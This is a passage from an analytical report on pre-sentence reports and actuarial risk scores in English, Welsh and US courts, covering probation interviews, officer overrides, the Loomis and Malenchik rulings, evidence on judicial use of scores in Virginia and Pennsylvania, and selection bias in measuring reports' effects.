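In England and Wales, requests for reports fell while reports were getting faster, which suggests that delay was not the main reason courts went without them. The share of reports given orally roughly doubled in the three years after the 2016 targets, but by 2019 fewer than half of community orders involved a report of any kind.

Speed may not have caused the fall. The drive for efficiency that produced the targets also encouraged judges to do without reports, as Leveson had recommended. Staff shortages probably contributed too, because a same-day report requires an officer who is free that day. Robinson and Wolcke still think the push for speed may have reduced requests. A court used to hearing a report within the hour might come to regard five days as too long, and pass sentence without a report if no officer is available.

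The pilot at least shows that courts can adjourn more often than other courts and still use more reports than they do. Its organisers had told staff which defendants should get a written report, and some officers found it useful to cite the pilot when they thought a case needed one.

In Pennsylvania, a same-day report would address the objection of the judge who would not keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks. It would do little to persuade judges who think reports repeat what the defendant says in court, because an officer with an hour to prepare has little other information.

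## How the probation officer writes the report and handles the score

Once a judge orders a report, a probation officer reads the records, interviews the defendant, checks what he says, assesses his risk and needs, and in some courts proposes a sentence. The interview and the checks can turn up facts that no risk score contains. The rest of the work relies heavily on the criminal record, which the score already uses.

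### Records and interview

HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) runs probation in England and Wales. Under HMPPS's *Probation Court Services Policy Framework* (2026), the officer begins with the prosecution's case summary, the list of past convictions and the service's own files, including old reports and risk assessments. If someone already supervises the defendant, the officer asks that person for an update. HMPPS also advises calculating one risk score, the All Reoffending Predictor, before the interview, because the score helps show which treatment programmes would suit the defendant.

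Pre-sentence reports in Cumberland County, Pennsylvania, cover work, education, family, criminal record, and drug and alcohol history, according to the county's *Report Writing Unit*. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's listed publications include a 2018 example of a fuller kind of report, with a risk-needs-responsivity assessment.

American officers often use a standard questionnaire in the interview. The forms O'Leary collected include questions about suicide attempts, the reasons for a divorce and satisfaction with a current job. A defendant may refuse to answer, or to sign the forms that release his medical and school records, but O'Leary found that nobody tells him he has this right. South Dakota's form includes a request not to skip any questions, and under Florida's policy the officer records a refusal to sign.

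English officers must interview the defendant in private and usually face to face. HMPPS counts a document as a pre-sentence report only if an interview informed it. If the defendant does not attend, the officer gives the court the information in the records but does not propose a specific sentence.

An interview can explain an entry on a defendant's record that a risk score only counts. Suppose two men breached earlier probation orders by missing appointments, one because he worked nights and the other because he was using heroin. Their records show the same breach. HMPPS asks officers to find out what stopped a defendant from complying and whether the obstacle is still there, which matters a good deal to a judge considering probation again.

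### Checking the defendant's account

Some American agencies tell officers to confirm a defendant's answers with his employer, relatives or housemates. In England and Wales, the compulsory checks focus on people the sentence might endanger. Officers must look for signs of domestic abuse in every case and ask the police about any they find. They must normally contact children's services if the defendant lives with children or sees them. Before proposing a curfew, they must speak to the main occupier of the address, since the order could keep the defendant in that person's home for up to 16 hours a day. If the answers have not arrived, the officer tells the court and cannot propose a curfew.

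These enquiries can uncover facts that a score based on convictions misses, such as repeated police visits to a couple's home. They can also bring in allegations that no court has tested, so HMPPS requires officers to say where the information came from and whether any proceedings followed. The defendant can see whatever the officer gives the court. But if the police or a local authority supply something in confidence, the officer may be able to write only that a requirement is unsuitable because of "sensitive information received", which leaves the judge without the evidence for that conclusion.

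American reports raise a similar problem in their account of the crime. Suppose prosecutors charge a man with assault and robbery, and he pleads guilty only to the robbery. Under the agency rules that O'Leary studied, the officer would still describe the alleged assault because it is in the arrest report. A score based on convictions would leave it out, so the report would give the judge information that the score does not, though nobody has proved it.

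### The officer's own risk assessment

An officer may add new scores to the case. English officers must calculate the All Reoffending Predictor and a second score for serious reoffending for every report. Without an interview, they can calculate these scores only from fixed facts.

The officer then rates the risk of serious harm, which is a different question from the risk of reoffending. A habitual shoplifter may be almost certain to steal again and very unlikely to injure anyone. HMPPS sets out four steps for this rating:

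1. Take the risk scores as a starting point.
2. Consider the long-term and recent influences on the defendant, good and bad.
3. Consider how soon harm might happen, given his present circumstances and those of any potential victim.
4. Choose a level: low, medium, high or very high.

Risk-needs assessments in the United States can take longer than some English reports. One widely known tool has 43 items, requires an interview and takes between 40 minutes and two hours, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Level of Service/Risk, Need, Responsivity (LS/RNR)*. The tool covers criminal history, attitudes, drug use, family, work and education.

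In England and Wales, a low score can lead to a less thorough investigation. HMPPS has introduced a short "verification report" for simple, low-risk cases in which the defendant has no significant need for rehabilitation. Staff use risk scores and their own judgement to decide who qualifies. The officer checks only whether the defendant could do unpaid work, keep to a curfew or comply with a few other punishments. HMPPS does not count this as a pre-sentence report. Cases of domestic abuse and sexual offending do not qualify.

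With Pennsylvania's instrument, by contrast, a low score prompts a recommendation for more information. The English approach saves officers' time for harder cases, but a mistakenly low score is harder to catch because it helps to limit the enquiries that might expose it. A compulsory screening interview reduces that danger.

### Correcting a score

A wrong entry in the criminal record is the simplest mistake to fix. Under Nevada's manual, which O'Leary quotes, officers go through the record with the defendant so that he can confirm or dispute it. If he disputes an entry, the officer refers him to his lawyer, who can ask the agency that keeps the record to correct it.

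In Pennsylvania, a probation officer's correction may come too late to affect whether the guideline form recommends that the judge get more information. Suppose the state's records wrongly give a man his brother's burglary conviction, and the extra point raises his score from 4 to 5. He moves from low to typical risk, so the form doesn't recommend more information. An officer might discover the error while preparing a report, but only if the judge had ordered one anyway.

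A score can also be out of date. A person's criminal record changes only when there is a new case, but their work, housing and drug use can change within weeks. An officer who uses a risk-needs tool can assess the person again. In California, the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* allows this before the usual 12 months are up, for example after a new felony conviction.

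Neither remedy helps when the tool does not score the fact. Pennsylvania's seven factors do not include a brain injury, 25 years in the same job or a relapse last month. An officer who learns of one of these can describe it in the report, but the score stays the same and the judge has to decide how much the fact matters.

Some tools also let officers override the result by assigning a different risk category. In Pennsylvania, software computes the score without an officer, so an override there would apply only to a county's own assessment. In the US federal system, a supervisor must approve each override. The Oregon Administrative Rules require officers to give a reason but leave approval to the counties. Oregon also lets officers record an override because someone is in custody or has absconded, so not every override is a judgement about risk.

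### Whether overrides improve predictions

Studies have mostly found that officers raise risk levels when they override them, and that the changed levels predict reoffending less well. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, analysed 259,571 people whom US federal officers assessed between 2012 and 2017. To help decide how closely to supervise people after sentence, the officers used a tool with 15 factors and four risk levels. They overrode the level for 27,480 people. About half of these overrides followed policies for particular groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences, and the rest were at the officer's own discretion.

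Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, asked similar questions about 40,539 people in Ontario. The table sets these two studies beside several earlier ones that Cohen and colleagues summarise:

| People assessed | Share overridden | Direction | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259,571 under US federal supervision | 10.6% | Nearly all upward | Worse |
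| 40,539 in Ontario | 15.4% | 94% upward | Generally worse |
| 24,245 Canadians convicted of non-sexual offences | 15.1% | Mostly upward | Worse |
| 1,905 Canadians convicted of sexual offences | 35.1% | Mostly upward | Worse |
| 184 young Canadians with non-sexual offences | 41.6% | All upward | Worse |
| 204 young Canadians with sexual offences | 74% | All upward | Worse |
| 3,646 Canadians on probation or released from custody | 6.5% | 61% downward | Worse for those overridden |

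A study of 11,008 young people in Ohio found that scores were overridden in 7 per cent of cases, with a drop in accuracy small enough that it could be due to chance. The Canadian studies all used versions of the same family of tools, so their results are not fully independent of one another.

An earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments, which Cohen and colleagues describe, found that people with an override reoffended at about the same rate as others who started at the same risk level. If officers were spotting dangers that the tool had missed, the people they moved up should have reoffended more often.

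There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, officers supervise people at higher levels more closely, which may prevent some crimes and bring others to light. Second, the federal studies counted any new arrest for a crime, while an officer who moves a sex offender to a higher level may be worrying about one rare and very serious offence. An override can make sense as a precaution even if it predicts ordinary arrests less accurately.

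The one-sidedness of these changes is harder to defend. The federal tool rated about 22,000 people high risk, its top level, and judging by the study's percentages, officers moved at most a few dozen of them down. Yet many people in a tool's top group do not reoffend. In Pennsylvania's test, nearly half did not. Officers have an obvious motive for caution, since a person they moved down may commit a crime that makes the news, while nobody hears about a person they moved up unnecessarily.

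The Pennsylvania Code's case for combining judgement with actuarial data depends on how officers combine them. In the override studies, letting officers change the risk category usually made it less accurate. But those studies are not evidence against describing an unusual fact in the report. For example, a judge can use a man's recent relapse to choose his treatment without anyone changing his risk level.

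### How independent the report is

The same convictions can count several times. Suppose a man has six old convictions for theft. They raise his risk score and his result on a risk-needs assessment that includes criminal history, and the officer uses them to describe his pattern of offending. If the police watched his neighbourhood more closely than others, that affects the score, the assessment and the officer's description.

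The officer may also know a score before meeting the defendant, as HMPPS advises. An officer who expects a high-risk man might ask more about his failures than about his job. This effect would not show up in the override studies, because they count only the cases in which an officer openly departed from the tool. A better test would have some officers write down their assessments before seeing the score and compare these with the assessments of officers who saw it first.

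A judge cannot always tell which tools influenced a report. HMPPS tells officers to complete a separate risk assessment when there are signs of partner abuse, but tells them not to mention it in the report. Officers must also use a digital tool, the Effective Proposal Framework, when choosing which sentence to propose, but need not mention it.

O'Leary raises a different doubt about independence, arguing that probation agencies make sentencing policy when they fill the gaps that statutes leave, and even decide what the facts are supposed to mean. Virginia's manual, for example, tells officers to classify being active in a church as "constructive", and to treat a man who only watches television in his spare time as having no activities worth specifying. The agency thereby settled the policy question of whether churchgoing should count in someone's favour at sentencing.

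Two thirds of the questionnaires O'Leary received ask about the criminal records or legal troubles of the defendant's relatives, although no statute explicitly requires this. Many agencies also want the officer's opinion of the defendant's remorse. A Wisconsin officer, for example, wrote that an apology "did not sound sincere", an impression the defendant has little chance of disproving.

Race may affect such impressions. O'Leary cites research in which juvenile probation officers were more likely to blame circumstances for the behaviour of white children. An officer writing a narrative can therefore introduce new bias as well as repeat bias already in the record. HMPPS requires senior officers to guard against unconscious bias, for example by auditing a sample of reports.

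Pressure from the court can also reduce an officer's independence. O'Leary describes articles from the 1980s by John Rosecrance, who had been a probation officer for 15 years and interviewed others who wrote reports. Rosecrance argued that officers based their recommendations mainly on the crime and the criminal record, and adjusted them in response to cues from judges, prosecutors and supervisors. Practice may have changed since then, but if officers still do this, a judge may find a recommendation persuasive partly because it reflects the judge's own views.

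O'Leary's argument shows that a report can be independent of the score and still lean towards punishment, but O'Leary leaves risk scores out of the analysis, so it does not show whether officers' narratives follow them. The facts most useful for testing a score come from outside the criminal justice system, and someone other than the defendant can confirm them. For example, an employer might confirm that a man with convictions from his twenties has worked at the same garage for 25 years. That information is independent of his criminal record, and the judge knows who provided it.

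### What English reports may propose

English officers end the report with a proposed sentence. They enter their assessment of the defendant's risk and needs into the Effective Proposal Framework, which lists the programmes and restrictions he qualifies for that are available in his area, and they choose from that list. A mistake in the risk assessment can therefore change the options officers consider, even if the judge never looks at the score.

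The proposal must also match the seriousness of the offence. An officer may not propose a heavier sentence just because the defendant would benefit from more help, and should instead point him towards services he can use voluntarily. HMPPS limits what officers may propose in other ways too, and the Sentencing Act 2026 led to a further restriction:

| Question for the court | What the report may contain |
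|---|---|
| Community order | A recommendation, with the requirements that suit the defendant |
| Immediate prison | A recommendation, if a community order is clearly outside the guideline range and the officer knows of no substantial mitigation |
| Suspended prison sentence | No recommendation |
| Whether the defendant is legally "dangerous", which can lead to a longer or life sentence | Information about the risk of serious harm, but no view on whether he meets the legal test |
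| Whether an exception to the 2026 presumption applies | An assessment of risks, behaviour and needs, but no recommendation |

Since 22 March 2026, a court that would have imposed a short prison sentence must suspend it unless there are exceptional circumstances or the defendant poses a significant risk of harm to a particular person. Poyntz and Callum (2026), in *Probation Service operational implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026*, told Crown Court judges that reports would make no recommendation on either exception, because that decision is the court's. The reports would still assess the defendant as before.

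Suppose a man has assaulted his former partner, and the judge is considering four months in prison. The probation officer learns that the man has twice waited outside her workplace since his arrest. The officer can describe this in the report and rate his risk of seriously harming her as high, but cannot advise that the exception applies or propose the suspended sentence he would get if it did not. If the officer thinks he is manageable in the community, the officer can recommend a community order.

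The restriction keeps a legal decision with the judge, who has also heard the lawyers' arguments. In this case it probably makes little difference, since a judge who reads that the man is a high risk to his former partner can easily conclude that the risk is "significant". A medium rating would be harder to use, because the judge would have to decide without the officer's advice whether medium risk is "significant". The ban on proposing suspended sentences also complicates any count of how often courts follow a report, since a court that suspends a sentence can never be doing exactly what the officer proposed.

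### AI-assisted drafting

AI could save officers time by transcribing interviews or by turning notes and records into a draft. Nobody appears to have published a test of either use in pre-sentence reports, so there are no error rates for them. General figures for transcription accuracy would not be enough, because software that gets only one word wrong in several thousand could still drop the "not" from an answer about drug use, and that could change the sentence the judge imposes. A useful test would count such errors and how many of them officers caught before the report reached the court.

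The draft's source also matters. A transcript can preserve what the defendant said, including details that a hurried officer would have left out of the notes. A draft written from the police file and old assessments might read just as well, but it would give the judge no new information to check the score against.

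## How the judge weighs the report and the score together

The finished report goes to the judge, who in many states also gets a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac count 28 states that use risk assessment at sentencing, and at least seven more where some counties do. The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Indiana have allowed the practice on the assumption that judges, who know more about the case than the score reflects, can decide how much weight to give the score. Research from Virginia and Pennsylvania partly tests that assumption.

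### Loomis and the five warnings

In early 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five crimes connected to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but admitted driving the same car later that evening. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, though the judge could still consider them at sentencing. The COMPAS assessment in his pre-sentence report rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned it when explaining the sentence of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

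Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways. His first argument was that he could not check the accuracy of his scores because the formula that produced them is secret. The state's supreme court replied that the tool used only public records and his own answers, which he could have denied or explained. This lets a defendant correct the facts that go into the formula, such as his number of past convictions, but he still cannot show that the formula gives them too much weight.

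Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, while COMPAS describes groups. The court agreed that COMPAS describes groups but held that his sentence was individualized enough, because it was not based only on the score, which a judge can disagree with. Finally, he objected that the tool used his gender. The court replied that using gender made the tool more accurate, and that he had not shown that the trial judge considered gender.

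The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence without a dissent, but the court limited what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. The court also ordered that every report with a COMPAS assessment carry five written warnings:

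- COMPAS is proprietary, so the court cannot learn how the scores are calculated.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular person as high risk.
- The tool relies on a national sample, and no study has validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- Its makers developed it to help the Department of Corrections make decisions after sentencing.

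The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *State v. Loomis* argues that warnings about risk scores will probably change little, because they give judges a reason to doubt a score but no way to tell how much less weight to give it. A score can also influence a judge who doubts it, because people start from the figure they are given and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Loomis's pre-sentence report contained a warning against using the scores to decide on prison or the length of a sentence, and the trial judge still referred to them.

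A judge who reads in the fourth warning only that studies "have raised questions" will find it hard to know what to discount, because the warning doesn't include the size of the problem or which defendants it affects. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Critics replied that such a gap can arise without bias in the tool when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reanalysed the same data with methods designed to separate causes from correlations, and concluded that the data contain racial bias and that models like COMPAS make it worse.

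Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required trial judges to put more on the record about the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS. She wrote that the supreme court had struggled to understand the tool, even after written briefs and a long oral argument. A trial judge with a full caseload has much less help.

### Indiana's rule

The Indiana Supreme Court had decided a similar case in 2010. Anthony Malenchik's pre-sentence report included results from the LSI-R, a risk-needs assessment, and from the SASSI, a questionnaire that screens for drug and alcohol dependence. According to the opinion in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, the trial judge told him that both scores were high, then said that his criminal history showed "a complete disregard of other people".

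The court upheld the use of such scores as "appropriate supplemental tools" (quoted in Indiana Office of Court Services, 2010) and did not order any warnings. It said the scores could not replace the judge's own decision about the length of a sentence, and it left their weight to the "sound discernment and discretion" of trial judges, as reported in The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used*.

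In a companion case, *J.S. v. State*, the court added that an LSI-R score is neither an aggravating circumstance (a reason for a heavier sentence) nor a mitigating one (a reason for a lighter sentence). The Indiana Office of Court Services quotes the court's view that a score should help the judge evaluate the other evidence and design a sentence for the individual. The trial judge had disregarded the score altogether, and the court found no error in that.

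Under this rule, a judge could use a high SASSI score to send a man to drug treatment but could not add a year to his sentence because of it. An appeal court would find this distinction hard to enforce. Malenchik's judge mentioned the scores and the criminal record one after the other, and nobody reading the transcript can tell how much each contributed.

### Can judges do the checking?

Both courts assumed that a judge with discretion will notice when a score is wrong or incomplete. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court decisions and manuals that make a similar assumption, including *Loomis* and *Malenchik*. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies rely on, and most research suggests they can't.

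Some people defer to a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. Others reject good advice. American judges who use risk tools before trial often depart from them, mostly to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They have also often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining how an algorithm works does not reliably help, because people given an explanation sometimes trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

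A score may also change what a judge thinks about. Experiments by several researchers, including Green and Chen (2020) in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, suggest that people who see a risk score give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge could therefore disagree with a particular score and still think more about future crime and less about how much blame the defendant deserves.

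Green concludes that requiring human oversight makes a poor tool look safe and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the agency that chose it to the person who used it. Green would instead require agencies to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and win public approval before adopting it. On this view, *Loomis* also contains a contradiction. The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it has no use if it may accompany only decisions the judge would have made anyway.

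The contradiction exists for decisions about prison and sentence length, but judges make other decisions too. A risk-needs assessment could affect which of two treatment programmes a judge chooses, or how often someone on probation must report, without making the sentence more severe. Indiana's rule seems to favour that kind of use.

The best reply to the rest of the argument is that judges know relevant facts that the score omits, and a pre-sentence report is one of the main ways they learn them. The psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example is a formula that predicts very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Evidence that people do badly when they second-guess an algorithm using the same facts does not show that they will do badly when they have new facts.

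Some evidence supports this reply. Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In a later study of how people use such a tool, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller when people made decisions with the algorithm's advice than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

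Probation officers who override a risk tool have information that the tool lacks, yet their changes have usually made predictions worse. Many people think they have found a fact that justifies overriding the score when they have found something that matters much less. The case for departing from the score is strongest when the report contains a fact that is unusual, well confirmed and strongly connected with reoffending.

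### What Virginia's judges did with low scores

Virginia's nonviolent risk assessment applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the score is low enough, the cover sheet has a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge can find the score in the worksheets behind the cover sheet.

In *Assessing Risk*, Garrett and Monahan report that 8,443 people were eligible in the 2016 fiscal year, and completed assessments were available for 7,416 of them. Of those 7,416, 46 per cent scored as low risk, or about 40 per cent of everyone eligible. Only 42 per cent of the low-risk group, roughly 1,430 people, received an alternative sentence, compared with 23 per cent of those who scored higher.

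Almost half (48 per cent) of the people given an alternative sentence still spent time in a local jail. The share of low-risk defendants given an alternative ranged from 7 per cent under one judge to 85 per cent under another. Chance and differences in caseload could explain some of that range, but probably not all of it.

Local services explain part of the variation. Judges gave alternatives without jail to 44 per cent of low-risk offenders in the areas with the fewest treatment resources and to 71 per cent in the areas with the most. Garrett and Monahan also surveyed the state's 161 circuit judges, and 85 replied. Most thought risk should count in sentencing drug and property offenders, and about half said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge who paid little attention to the worksheets said, "I also don't go to psychics." Seventy per cent of respondents called local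 alternatives such as drug treatment "less than adequate", and another 5 per cent said they were virtually non-existent.

A judge may believe a low score and still send the defendant to jail because the county has no treatment place. A pre-sentence report could help if the officer has found one.

### Whether the scores improved sentencing in Virginia

To find out what the tool itself had changed, Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just above and just below the cut-off. Those just below it, who had the ticked box, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

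They then compared sentences in the two years before the tool went statewide in July 2002 with those in the two years after. To allow for other changes over time, they used ineligible defendants as a comparison group. Overall, eligible defendants were no less likely to be locked up than before, and their sentences were no shorter. The tool had shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with higher ones. Judges seem to have taken an empty box as a sign that the defendant was dangerous, although officially it meant only that the ordinary guidelines applied.

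New felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, although this shift should have reduced crime if the scores had helped judges pick out the people most likely to reoffend. Stevenson (2024), summarising the final version of the study, wrote that the results ruled out even small declines in reoffending.

Age was one reason. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only nine. Judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency and declined to follow the tool. Stevenson and Doleac estimated its effect on defendants under 23, relative to older ones, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed its recommendations:

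| Effect on defendants under 23 | Actual | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | Up 12% | Up 53% |

Stevenson and Doleac add in the 2024 published version of their study that full compliance with the tool would have reduced incarceration overall. Judges' discretion protected young defendants from the tool's effects, but it also prevented much of the reduction in imprisonment that the tool was meant to produce.

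The results on race were less clear. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants whose guidelines recommended the same sentence. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had widened racial gaps in sentencing, though their data could not rule out an increase of up to 12 per cent in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences. The gap did widen in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, which also found less jail for low-risk people and apparent discrimination against Black offenders.

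The evidence from Virginia partly supports both sides of the argument about oversight. Judges there did not simply defer to the tool, but their departures from it sometimes increased racial disparity, as Green would expect. Their leniency towards young people was more defensible, but it did not depend on information the tool lacked, since the tool already counted age. Their disagreement was about how age should affect a sentence, because a 20-year-old may be both more likely to reoffend and less to blame. Choosing between those considerations is a judge's job, even if the score becomes more accurate.

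The Virginia studies are weaker evidence about pre-sentence reports. Virginia requires a report only for certain felonies, so some of these judges probably had one and others did not. Neither pair of researchers compared the two groups, so their results cannot show whether judges with a report departed from the score more wisely than those without one. Many sentences also came from plea agreements, in which the prosecutor may have had more influence than the judge.

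Virginia's separate risk tool for sex offences suggests that judges may also use low scores to protect themselves when they are lenient. The tool could only raise the guideline range, yet after it was introduced, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gives them some protection if they are lenient and the defendant commits another crime. If that explains the drop, the score changed the sentence without necessarily changing the judge's opinion of the defendant. A favourable report from a probation officer could provide the same protection.

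### An experiment with real reports

In 2013, while developing its risk instrument, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing tested how people combine a report with a score. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment. The survey went by email to about 1,000 people who worked in the criminal courts of four counties, and 200 completed it, including 24 judges, 73 probation officers and 87 prosecutors and public defenders.

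Each participant read one-page summaries of six real pre-sentence reports. After each summary, they estimated the defendant's chance of rearrest within three years. They then saw the defendant's score on an early version of the Pennsylvania scale, along with the rearrest rate for people with that score, and made a second estimate.

| Case | Rearrest rate for that score | Average estimate after the report | Average estimate after the score |
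|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Drug delivery 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Drug delivery 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

Participants' average first estimate of each defendant's risk was higher than the rate for that defendant's score. In the four cases with lower rates, seeing the score reduced the average estimate, but by at most about two fifths of the gap. In the two cases with the highest rate, the average estimate rose slightly, which could easily be due to chance. Participants changed 45 per cent of their individual estimates, and 13 per cent of participants changed none.

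The participants therefore used the score but did not let it replace their own view. Ruback and colleagues suggest several reasons why it did not have more effect. One is that the summary already contained all the facts behind the score, so the participants may have thought the score added nothing new. But the score also reflected a comparison of those facts with thousands of earlier cases, which no reader could have made from the summary.

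Showing participants the points for each factor, rather than only the total score, made no detectable difference, although they strongly preferred to see the points. This suggests that giving judges the detail would make them more satisfied with a score without changing how they use it. In later discussions, most participants wanted the score to be just one more piece of information, partly because they worried about bias in arrest data.

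The experiment had no comparison group that made a second estimate without seeing a score, so some of the change may have come from reconsidering the case. The participants also knew that no real person's sentence depended on their answers. The researchers did not report whether the six defendants were arrested again, so we can't tell whether estimates that moved closer to the score became more accurate.

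### When the report and the score disagree

The largest disagreement was over the second drug case. After reading the summary, participants put the chance of another arrest at about 64 per cent, while the rate for people with the same score was 26 per cent. When they learned the rate, they lowered their estimate to about 50 per cent. This compromise is justified only if something in the report makes this defendant riskier than others with the same score.

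Of every 100 people with this score, 26 are arrested again and 74 are not. Suppose the report reveals a recent relapse into drug use, and that 20 of the 26 had relapsed but only 11 of the 74 had. Then 20 of the 31 people who had relapsed are arrested again, or about 65 per cent, which is close to the participants' first estimate. For that estimate to be right, a relapse would have to be about five times as common among people who are arrested again as among those who are not. Even the second estimate of 50 per cent would require it to be nearly three times as common. A judge will rarely have such figures, but can still ask whether a fact is likely to be that informative.

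The judge should first ask which facts in the report are missing from the score (here work, education, family, mental health and drug use) and who confirmed them, then whether each fact bears on the risk of another arrest or on something else. A relapse may raise the risk, but it may also be a reason for treatment. A troubled childhood may reduce the defendant's blame but do little to predict another arrest.

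The judge should ask what the score's makers were trying to predict. Here it was any arrest within three years, so even the 26 per cent includes people arrested for minor offences. The judge should also ask whether the recorded facts are correct, how recently anyone tested the scale on local defendants, and what rate the label or number stands for. Virginia's worksheets give only a ranking, not a rate of reoffending. An Iowa appeal judge, quoted in *Assessing Risk*, objected to "mere conclusions" being "paraded around our courtrooms without statistical context".

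The order in which the judge reads the report and the score may also matter. Green cites evidence that people use an algorithm's advice better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. A judge could read the report first, write down an estimate and the facts behind it, and then look at the score. In Wisconsin, that would mean moving the COMPAS pages from the report to a separate document. If the score differed from the estimate, the judge would at least know which facts the difference rested on and could ask the officer or the lawyers about them at the hearing.

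Agreement about risk would still not determine the sentence. In the second drug case, the court had sentenced the defendant to between one and two years in state prison, but 29 per cent of the participants who had read the summary and seen the score chose prison.

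## Whether reports change sentences, and how to measure it

Judges usually have a reason for ordering a pre-sentence report, and that reason often affects the sentence too. For example, the defendant may be facing prison, or the case may be hard to decide. Defendants with reports therefore differ from those without them even before the reports are written. Comparing the two groups' sentences mixes the effect of these differences with the effect of the reports, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

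### How reports can seem to cause prison sentences

Suppose a court sentences 1,000 people. In 800 clear cases, almost everyone expects probation, and the judges send 10 per cent to prison. In the other 200, the judges are in doubt and imprison half. Reports don't change any sentences in this court, but the judges order them in 160 of the doubtful cases and only 40 of the clear ones.

| Imprisoned | With a report | Without a report |
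|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 4 of 40 (10%) | 76 of 760 (10%) |
| Doubtful cases | 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All cases | 84 of 200 (42%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |

On its own, the bottom row wrongly suggests that reports more than triple the chance of prison, and such a comparison can even hide a benefit. If reports lowered the imprisonment rate in doubtful cases from 50 to 40 per cent, they would keep 16 people out of prison, yet 34 per cent of people with a report would still be imprisoned, compared with 12 per cent of those without one.

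The bias can also make reports look more effective than they are. Ohio judges normally need a report before they impose probation for a felony, but not before they impose prison. If they ordered reports only after settling on probation, everyone with a report would avoid prison, even if the reports didn't affect the sentence.

In the invented court, the solution is to compare cases in which the judge was unsure only with other such cases. Real court records include the offence, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not how unsure the judge was.

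*Presentence Investigation Reports and Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Sentencing* (Monaghan and Konefal, 2023) used the Commission's Pennsylvania data for 2006 to 2016 and found that people with a completed report received more severe sentences overall. Its findings on racial disparities were mixed. The association does not show that the reports made anyone's sentence harsher, because some Pennsylvania judges order reports only after trials for serious offences, which would bring longer sentences anyway.

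A study of 1988 Crown Court sentencing in Mid-Glamorgan, south Wales, tried to reduce the bias by sorting defendants into risk groups. It compared people who had a full social inquiry report, as the reports were then called, with people who did not but for whom the local probation service would have written one. Among older adults in the middle-risk group, 37 per cent of those with a report went straight into custody, compared with 18 per cent of those without.

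Reports may have caused some of that difference, for example by informing the judge of a failed spell of supervision. But all of it could be explained by doubtful cases within the middle group being more likely to have reports. At the invented court's imprisonment rates, the Mid-Glamorgan figures would result if about two thirds of people with a report and one fifth of those without were doubtful cases. For high-risk defendants, the study reached the opposite conclusion, that reports made non-custodial sentences available. It recommended clearer limits on custody so that ordering reports would be less likely to increase its use by accident.

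### The Dutch comparison

Dutch researchers came closer to comparing similar cases. In the Netherlands, the prosecutor usually requests the report. Judges have wide discretion because the law sets a maximum penalty for each crime, but the minimum prison term is one day and no guidelines bind them, so a report could influence the sentence considerably.

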